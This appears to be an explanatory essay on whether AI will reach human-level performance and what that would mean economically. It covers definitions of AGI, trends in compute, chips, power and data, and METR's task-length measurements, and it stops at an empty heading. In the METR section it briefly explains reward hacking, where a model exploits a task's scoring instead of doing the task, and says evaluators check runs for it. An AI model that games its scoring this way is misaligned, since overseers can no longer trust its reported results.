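# Whether AI will reach human-level performance across most fields, and what that means for work, industry and the power of states

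## What human-level AI means and why the economic question depends on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people do with their minds, such as reading, calculating, writing and planning. For most of the field's history, each system did one thing, for example playing chess or flagging suspicious card payments. The field now centres on general-purpose models, and a single one can draft a contract, find a fault in software and answer a chemistry question. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. In December 2026, the leading ones available to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

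Current AI models beat experts at some work and fail at other work that an office junior handles easily. It is unclear whether they will come to match people across most fields, and how much of the economy would then depend on them. Well-informed people's forecasts differ by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this gap to differing definitions, since forecasters use the same words for different events. The rest is real disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

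### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by billions of connections, each with an adjustable strength called a parameter or weight. Nobody writes the rules it follows. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text. The network predicts a missing word, and software compares the prediction with the real word, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This happens trillions of times. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant.

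Scaling means improving models by using more computing power and data, and at this stage it works with some regularity: each tenfold increase in computing power has brought a steady gain across many tests. 80,000 Hours, in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026), puts the growth in computing power for training at more than fourfold a year, with better algorithms getting about three times as much out of it each year. (80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation that urges people to work on the risks of AI.)

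The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and the developers' software adjusts the parameters to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. At first, human raters scored the attempts and rewarded answers they found helpful. Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly and objectively, such as a sum with a known answer or a program with tests. The gains were large. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written for people with doctorates in the field, OpenAI's GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023. In late 2024 OpenAI's o1, made by applying reinforcement learning to a later model, answered 70% correctly, about as well as the doctorate holders.

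Some work is much harder to verify than other work. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a plan to enter the Brazilian market was good. Developers can still get some training signal from work like the market plan, for instance by having another model grade it, but that signal is slower and noisier. Much of the argument about how AI will develop next starts from this difference.

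Reinforcement learning also made it worthwhile to let models "think" for longer when they are used, by generating intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and stays dry until drowned. A model that answers at once gives "sugar cube", with a confident but bad justification. A model that works through the lines tries a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, and settles on the coffee bean. The extra steps use more computing power on every question, so a customer can now get a better answer from the same model by paying more. That complicates any definition of human-level performance, because a model's level depends partly on how much the customer spends.

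To turn a model into an agent, developers surround it with software called scaffolding, which supplies a memory, a web browser and a way to run programs. The model makes a plan, uses a tool, takes in the result, revises the plan and repeats until it reaches the goal. Small differences in an agent's reliability at each step can greatly change how often it finishes a task. 80,000 Hours gives the example of booking a hotel, which takes perhaps 20 steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes all 20 in about 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 82%. These figures assume that one error ruins the job, so they understate the success of an agent that can notice and repair its mistakes, but they help explain why agents can look useless at a kind of work for years and then become useful within months.

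Learning on the job is missing from all this. Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that a new employee learns something from nearly every correction. The parameters of today's models, by contrast, stay fixed while customers use them. An agent can keep notes, but whether notes are an adequate substitute for experience is an open question.

### Three definitions and an accountant

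Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people on most cognitive work. Human-level performance means doing a task at least as well as some stated group of people, so the standard depends heavily on which group is chosen. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. That is a low standard for economic purposes, since most well-educated adults cannot audit a bank or wire a house. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has used "AGI" for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as experts, even when a project lasts for months. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work", which leaves open how much is "most" and whether physical work such as bricklaying counts.

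Three definitions that recur in the forecasts are more exact. One comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of scientists, economists, industry figures and skilled forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

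An older definition dates back at least to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) kept that wording and told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

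The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a third definition in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group places this milestone after the automation of coding. Other forecasters watch for a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

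| Definition | Whom AI must match or beat | On which work | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel's AGI | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Up to five times human labour |
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers | Every task, physical ones included | Less than human labour |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | No limit stated |

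Suppose an accountant's work costs the employer $60 an hour. A new system does better than nine in ten accountants on 93 of every 100 desk tasks, such as reconciling ledgers, preparing tax returns and drafting financial statements, and it costs $200 for the work an accountant does in an hour. For accountancy, it passes both of LEAP's tests, since the cost ceiling would be $300. It falls far short of high-level machine intelligence because it costs more than the person, is worse at questioning a director about missing invoices, and cannot count stock in a warehouse. It also falls short of Top-Expert-Dominating AI if the best tax specialists still beat it on an unusual cross-border merger. The employer has little reason to dismiss anybody and would keep the system for work where speed justifies the higher price.

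Suppose a different system outperforms the best accountants at every cognitive task but costs $2,000 for an hour's worth of work. It qualifies as top-expert-dominating in this field but is too expensive to meet the other two definitions. Firms would use it for mergers and leave payroll to people. A system that is no better than an average accountant but costs $1 an hour meets none of the three definitions, yet it could put more accountants out of work than both of the expensive systems.

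So the definitions do not line up in order of economic effect, in large part because of price. Price may not be an obstacle for long, however. 80,000 Hours estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, and such gains usually make models cheaper to run as well. If running costs fell at that rate, the $2,000 system would cost $20 four years later. The missing tasks and the warehouse look to me like longer-lasting obstacles than price, or at least no comparable rule of thumb exists for them.

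The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify logically. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest that people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation", or considered what employers would adopt instead of what would be feasible.

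### From capability to the economy

Economic centrality is the degree to which output, jobs, investment and national power depend on AI. AI could become central without meeting any of the definitions above, just as electricity is central without being intelligent, or it could meet one of them and remain marginal for years. Once a capability exists, firms and people still have to adopt it, and adoption has to change output before the effects reach jobs, companies and states.

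Sarma and colleagues divide the path from a new AI capability to its effects into three stages: the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is used in widespread products; and it measurably affects productivity, employment or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 can therefore both be right.

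People disagree about every step of the argument, including how capable AI will become. Tawil contrasts an "alarmed" camp, which expects AI to replace a large part of office work over roughly the next decade, with a "patient" camp, which expects several decades of gradual change. In 80,000 Hours' reconstruction, the patient camp accepts that AI will become superhuman at well-defined tasks but expects models to stay poor at long, ill-defined work that nobody can grade quickly. It also thinks most knowledge jobs involve a lot of this work. 80,000 Hours replies that models are improving at messy tasks too, though from a lower starting point, and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%.

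The next dispute is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms and people. Tawil observes that people may still have to check all the work of an AI model that is right 99% of the time, because nobody knows where the errors are, and that checking a financial model can take nearly as long as building one. Licensing rules in medicine, law and finance also restrict what AI may do. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a sepsis-detection tool from the company Epic that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

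Productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the first use of electricity by two to four decades, which gives some support to the view that AI's economic effects will take time. Sarma and colleagues caution against relying on the comparison, since software spreads over the internet and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But starting to use a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI is transformative but still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects arrive.

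Adoption does not translate directly into output either, because bottleneck tasks, which other tasks depend on, limit total output until they too are automated. If AI makes a software engineer ten times faster at coding, and coding is half the job, a project that took 100 hours still takes 55, because the other half of the work still takes 50. The engineer's output rises by only about 80%. Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* separates three measures that people often confuse: what a model can do, how much more a worker produces with it, and how productive a whole economy is. The last two can lag well behind the first.

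Higher output may mean more jobs or fewer. In Tawil's example, four checkout kiosks and one supervisor replace four cashiers. Output per worker rises but employment falls, because shoppers do not buy more groceries when the checkout is automatic. Employment can hold steady or grow where lower prices bring in many new customers, as the economist David Autor expects in healthcare, education and software. Tawil's third camp, the "excited", adds that people will spend part of their gains on services they want from other people. How workers fare also depends on the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, which can fall even as a country grows richer.

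The gains could go to AI developers, to the businesses that use their models, or to customers through lower prices. If freely available models stay close behind the best ones, developers will struggle to charge much, however useful their products are.

States can gain power from AI before it spreads through the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that dangerous capabilities can matter before they are in wide use. In cybersecurity, for example, a government with early access to a model that finds unknown software flaws gains an advantage over its rivals even if businesses never use the model. But AI increases tax revenue and industrial strength only as fast as firms put it to work.

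## Whether the growth in computing power and data can continue

One way to forecast AI is to extend the trends in what developers put into it. Computing power, money, electricity and data are easier to measure than ability, and they have grown at fairly steady rates for more than a decade. The fullest forecast of this kind is *AI in 2030*, which the research group Epoch AI published in September 2025 with funding from Google DeepMind. The method has a decent record on inputs, since extending the trend as it stood in 2020 would have given a reasonably accurate prediction of the size of the largest training run of 2024.

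Forecasters must then assume that more computing power and data will keep producing better models, and that link is weaker. On GPQA, the science test on which o1 matched doctorate holders, differences in training compute explain less than half of the variation in models' scores. Epoch AI also accepts that the method cannot predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows how much computing power AGI would take or whether it also needs a new idea.

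### What the growth rates imply for 2030

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the number of FLOP used to train a frontier language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounts for most of the difference, since a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year.

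The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run at the start of 2030 would use about 1,400 times as much, or 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and cost about 280 times as much. If better methods also kept tripling what developers get from each FLOP every year, the combined gain would be nearly 200,000-fold. For comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates a gain of about 300,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-2 could just about keep to a topic for a couple of paragraphs.

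Epoch AI's own projection for 2030 is lower, at about 10²⁹ FLOP, which would require only a little more than threefold growth a year from Grok 4. The lower figure looks safer because the fivefold rate is based mostly on older models, as companies have published little about the size of their training runs since early 2025. OpenAI also used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

The efficiency figure is even less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year rather than threefold, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold, but for a narrower quantity, the rate at which the computing power needed to match an existing model falls.

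Algorithmic progress may also slow down whenever the growth of computing power does. Earlier work had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tested the main innovations of those years on small models and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest appeared only as training runs grew. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less computing power than its predecessor in a tiny run and 26 times less in a run thirty times larger. The paper had to extrapolate over five further orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real models, so the result is tentative.

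### Why steady progress needs multiplying inputs

Test scores rise roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. On GPQA, recent models gained about 14 percentage points per tenfold increase. Suppose a model scores 40% after a $10 million training run. At constant computing prices, a score of 54% would cost $100 million, 68% $1 billion and 82% $10 billion.

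By the same rule, if computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, the score rises by 14 × log₁₀ *g* points a year. Fivefold growth gives about 10 points and 1.5-fold growth gives about 2.5. A slowdown from fivefold to 1.5-fold growth would cut annual progress by about three quarters, even though developers would still be training larger models every year.

### Capital, power, chips and data

Epoch AI examined the four inputs that seemed most likely to run short and concluded that none would clearly stop the trend before 2030. It was least sure whether investors would fund the continued growth.

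A cluster of chips for the largest training run of 2030 would cost around $200 billion, close to 1% of American GDP in 2025. Epoch AI thought developers could justify that if their revenue kept tripling each year. Revenue has grown faster than that so far. 80,000 Hours puts frontier AI revenue at about $100 billion a year in September 2026, with 5.5-fold growth during 2026. Spending has also risen, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But AI investment already takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies, so the next few doublings of investment will have to be funded by AI revenue or borrowing.

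Electricity has been less of an obstacle than many people feared. The largest training runs of 2025 drew over 100 megawatts, and if the trend continued, those of 2030 would need about 10 gigawatts, more than all but the largest power stations generate. Epoch AI expected developers to find enough power until at least 2028 by splitting runs between sites and building their own solar panels, batteries and gas generators. Builders can now finish a gigawatt data centre in about two years. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a standard unit of comparison. Later growth will be harder to power. 80,000 Hours calculates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 even if annual sales stay flat, so another tenfold increase would take 40%. Developers could outbid most other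 users, since electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model, but that much demand would still require new power stations.

Chips have turned out to be the tightest of the four constraints. TSMC makes the processor for nearly every advanced AI chip and joins it to fast memory from three suppliers. Memory was probably the scarcest part in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Even so, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the 2.3-fold growth in total capacity that Epoch AI projected.

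Estimates differ on how much of the world's advanced chip production AI already uses, and so on how much room remains for growth. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins the parts, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. At 12%, AI companies could expand several times over by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. 80,000 Hours says AI already takes around half of the most advanced capacity, which leaves room for one doubling. The two estimates may cover different things, since designers of AI chips could hold a large share of 3-nanometre capacity but a small share of advanced production overall. I-Connect007 reports that they have been moving from 4-nanometre to 3-nanometre manufacturing since late 2025. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie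 and Wang, 2026) describes a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers by March 2026, which suggests that the 12% figure is out of date.

The public internet holds between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of human-written text, and developers could use all of it before 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. Epoch AI expected images, video and synthetic data (data generated by models) to fill the gap. Synthetic data has done so in mathematics and programming, because developers can train the next model on answers that software has marked correct. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of tokens of training material this way. Developers still have no comparable supply of good data for work whose results nobody can check quickly.

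### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of AI capability and compared how well the curves predicted later results that were not used to fit them. The measures were Epoch AI's general index, which combines many tests into one score; METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete; an index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

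The first three showed a clear break. They were predicted best by two straight lines, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the general index, the pace rose from 6 points a year to 14. WeirdML showed no break. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest break could have gone undetected.

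The three measures that sped up draw mainly on programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works best in these fields because software can check the answers, and developers also chose to focus on them. The acceleration may be much weaker in other fields, but the four measures do not provide enough evidence to tell.

Part of the speed-up may also be temporary. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. By October 2026 it used the majority, according to 80,000 Hours, so it can now grow only as fast as the total. However, the speed-up came from a new method that no extrapolation of computing power would have revealed, which is a reason not to trust smooth curves.

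### Four trajectories to 2030

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2025 and interviewed experts for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper. They found four trajectories plausible and declined to assign them probabilities.

| Trajectory | What AI can do in 2030 | What would bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, with detailed instructions and checking | Existing methods reach their limits, or investment collapses |
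| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days, with people reviewing important decisions | Returns to scaling shrink and no major new method appears |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer-based tasks that take a month, though AI still learns poorly on the job | Larger training runs, or innovations as important as those of the past decade |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, though most robots still lag behind people | Scaling, new breakthroughs and AI's own help with AI research |

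Hobbs and colleagues compare a plateau in AI progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots because flying closer to the speed of sound cost too much. Such a plateau would not stop AI from spreading, just as it did not stop people from flying.

Progress has already undercut the most pessimistic case, at least in software. In the stall trajectory, models in 2030 would complete four-hour programming tasks half the time, and in the slow one they would complete two-day tasks. By September 2026 frontier models had passed 16 hours on METR's tests, which also include cybersecurity and machine learning. Progress could still stall at this higher level, and software has always been the models' strongest area. The paper's figures for web browsing and simulated robotics are much lower.

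### Why the growth cannot last much beyond 2030

AI developers have expanded faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output, but that share cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

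After that they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. For them to keep quadrupling, total spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year from a base of about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Chip manufacturing also limits the growth of computing power. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. 80,000 Hours suggests that from 2029, even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines for chip production to grow by 20% a year. If chips improve by 30% a year, computing power for training would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. Progress that now takes two years would then take three to five years.

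The supply of researchers is also strained. Each new discovery tends to be harder than the last, so keeping a constant pace requires an ever larger workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in early 2025. 80,000 Hours estimates that if researchers and chips both run short, two years' worth of progress would take five to seven years.

Some therefore argue that the years around 2030 are decisive, because by then either AI will earn enough money and do enough research to sustain its own development, or progress will slow. The forecasts of AI-driven research cover the first possibility in detail. The timing is less certain than the reasoning. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years, and would presumably build faster if its customers had trillions in revenue. Even if spending stayed flat, the world's stock of chips would keep growing for years.

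### The case that scaling is not enough

Bouchard (2025) argues in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* that no attainable amount of computing power would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. Bouchard defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little experience, and today's models learn very slowly. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, played the equivalent of 60,000 years of games against itself. Even a very high estimate of the time a human professional needs is 23 years, which makes the person more than 2,500 times faster.

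Extra data can make up for slow learning only where the data exists, and there are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions or closed-door negotiations. Slow learning is also a problem when circumstances change. Some leading StarCraft players believed they had learned AlphaStar's habits by playing it repeatedly, but AlphaStar could not learn theirs because its parameters no longer changed. Bouchard thinks nearly every occupation involves this sort of adjustment, research most of all.

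One reply is that slow learning matters less when a model has to learn only once. Every human professional has to be trained separately, whereas a developer can train one model and run millions of copies. This helps with tax law, where there is plenty of text to train on, but hardly at all with the habits of a particular client.

Erdil (2025) replies more ambitiously in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that a task should be judged by how hard it is for any learning system, with the human brain as proof of what is possible. By the age of 30, a brain has performed perhaps 10²⁴ operations, and Grok 4's training used about 500 times that. Erdil concludes that the hardware is good enough and that what is needed is a better learning algorithm, which Bouchard could largely accept. They differ on how hard the algorithm will be to find. Erdil assumes that the computing power needed for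 the search lies somewhere between what the field has already used and a ceiling for what evolution could have used, with each order of magnitude equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover about a fifth of that range, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to allow for doubts about the model, then treats 10% as a minimum because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing power. Treating each order of magnitude as equally likely expresses ignorance, but it is hard to derive a probability as low as one in a thousand from that assumption.

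The results of 2026 refute one of Bouchard's claims. Bouchard asked why language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and doubted that a millionfold increase in scale would change this. By September 2026 an OpenAI model had solved more than 100 open problems in mathematics. Epoch AI was also too cautious in 2025, when it listed proving a substantive new theorem unaided among the tasks on which scaling had brought little improvement.

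The claim about slow learning has held up better. For one proof on a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, OpenAI's models wrote over 100 billion tokens, which 80,000 Hours equates to about a thousand years of human thought. Such inefficient learning can still work in mathematics because a model can practise without limit and software can check every step. Hobbs and colleagues note that skills learned this way seem to transfer to other work less well than those from pretraining. They think longer working memory and better note-taking might gradually approximate learning on the job, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

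## How long a task AI can complete

Trends in computing power measure the inputs to AI, so researchers have to test models to find out what they can do. Most tests stop being informative within a year or two because the best models come close to a perfect score. METR's time horizon is meant to stay useful for longer. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Models from 2019 and 2026 can then be compared on the same scale, provided that METR has tasks short enough for the older models and long enough for the newer ones.

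### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person 30 seconds or less; one is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from about a minute to about 30 hours, and the last seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 while keeping all its functions.

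METR then times professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, whom it pays to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which limits the effect of one slow worker. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

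METR then has an agent attempt each of the same tasks in six independent runs. Software scores the results, and people check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the last step is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. This produces an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

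p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*. Each model has two fitted numbers, the 50% horizon *h* and the steepness of the curve *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average *β* on the original tasks is roughly 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

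For a model with a one-hour horizon and that average slope, the curve gives these chances:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon is therefore 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. The ratio follows from the slope, because setting *p* to 0.8 gives log₂(h/t) = ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.3 doublings. Kwa and colleagues also found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons in their data.

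A two-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success rates vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

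### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025 the best model that Kwa and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning that it was expected to complete half of the tasks that take skilled people that long. Across 13 frontier models released since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every seven months. There were signs of faster growth in 2024, but there were too few models to be sure.

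In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new suite, horizons since 2024 had doubled every 89 days. The larger suite soon proved too easy as well. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates are imprecise when a model succeeds at nearly every task, because there are few failures to fit the curve to. By May METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

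In June, METR (2026) ran a quicker check on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not find an upper limit to its abilities. But Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research problem it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

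*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, addressed both problems by adding much longer tasks with checkable answers and more open-ended ones. On the longer tasks, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days. The horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

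If task length had kept doubling every seven months, as it did originally, it would have grown from 50 minutes in March 2025 to only about six hours by November 2026. The two endpoints alone imply a doubling roughly every four months. That is a little slower than the fitted rate, but the figures come from different sets of tasks, so the difference may mean nothing.

The open-ended tasks required the kind of judgement AI would need to do AI research alone. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. People did better than the models on these tasks, although models are also improving at work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered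 none of the AI-designed tests useful. This second-hand summary may be blunter than METR's own result.

METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, before release. It judged the model a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic was able to review and edit METR's summary of these findings before METR approved the final text.

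### What the trend gives if it continues

A full-time work year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes about 6.2 doublings (log₂(2,000 ÷ 27)). That would take about 22 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, ending in autumn 2028, or about 43 months if each takes seven, ending in mid-2030.

The length of task AI can complete must double another 2.6 times to reach a work month of 167 hours. That would happen in September 2027 at the fast rate and in mid-2028 at the slow one. Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation in 2025 and got a range from late 2028 to early 2031. Task length has grown so much since then that even if growth returned to the slower rate, AI would reach a work month before the early end of their range.

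The result depends on the reliability required and the kind of work. Requiring 80% reliability cuts the starting point to about 5.4 hours, if the usual fivefold gap still holds. For some kinds of work, horizons may be a hundred times shorter than on METR's tasks. That figure is an illustration, but METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

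| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 3.6 months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 5.4 hours (METR's tasks, 80% success) | 8.5 | 31 months | 60 months |
| 16 minutes (work at which models are 100 times weaker) | 12.9 | 46 months | 90 months |

Because growth is exponential, an error in the starting point shifts the forecast surprisingly little. If AI can now complete only tasks a hundred times shorter than assumed, it reaches any given task length two years later at the fast growth rate and less than four years later at the slow one. The growth rate matters at least as much, and nobody can know it in advance.

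These calculations are a forecast only if there is reason to think the doubling will continue at a particular rate, and the past trend does not provide one. METR's estimate of the doubling time has gone from seven months to 2.9 and then to 3.6, as the tasks and the period covered changed. Part of the recent speed may be a temporary gain from reinforcement learning. The slower path would end in 2030, about when growth in computing power may slow.

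METR defends using an exponential curve because it fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects a curve that levels off because the data show no slowdown yet, and without one, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. That is a fair reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that none exists. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the January suite, fitted four plausible growth curves and found that they described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

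The length of task AI can complete can be hard to forecast even a year ahead. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher who now works at METR, recounts guessing in January that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 had made that guess look far too low, and Cotra raised it to over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The new tasks make the comparison imperfect, but the January guess, which mostly extended the trend, has so far been more accurate than the revision.

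The prediction is also hard to test. The human attempts in the first paper took 2,529 hours in total, and timing one person on a single year-long task would take nearly as many hours of work. METR would presumably have to estimate the lengths of such tasks, as it already does for many of its longest ones.

### How reliable are the human times?

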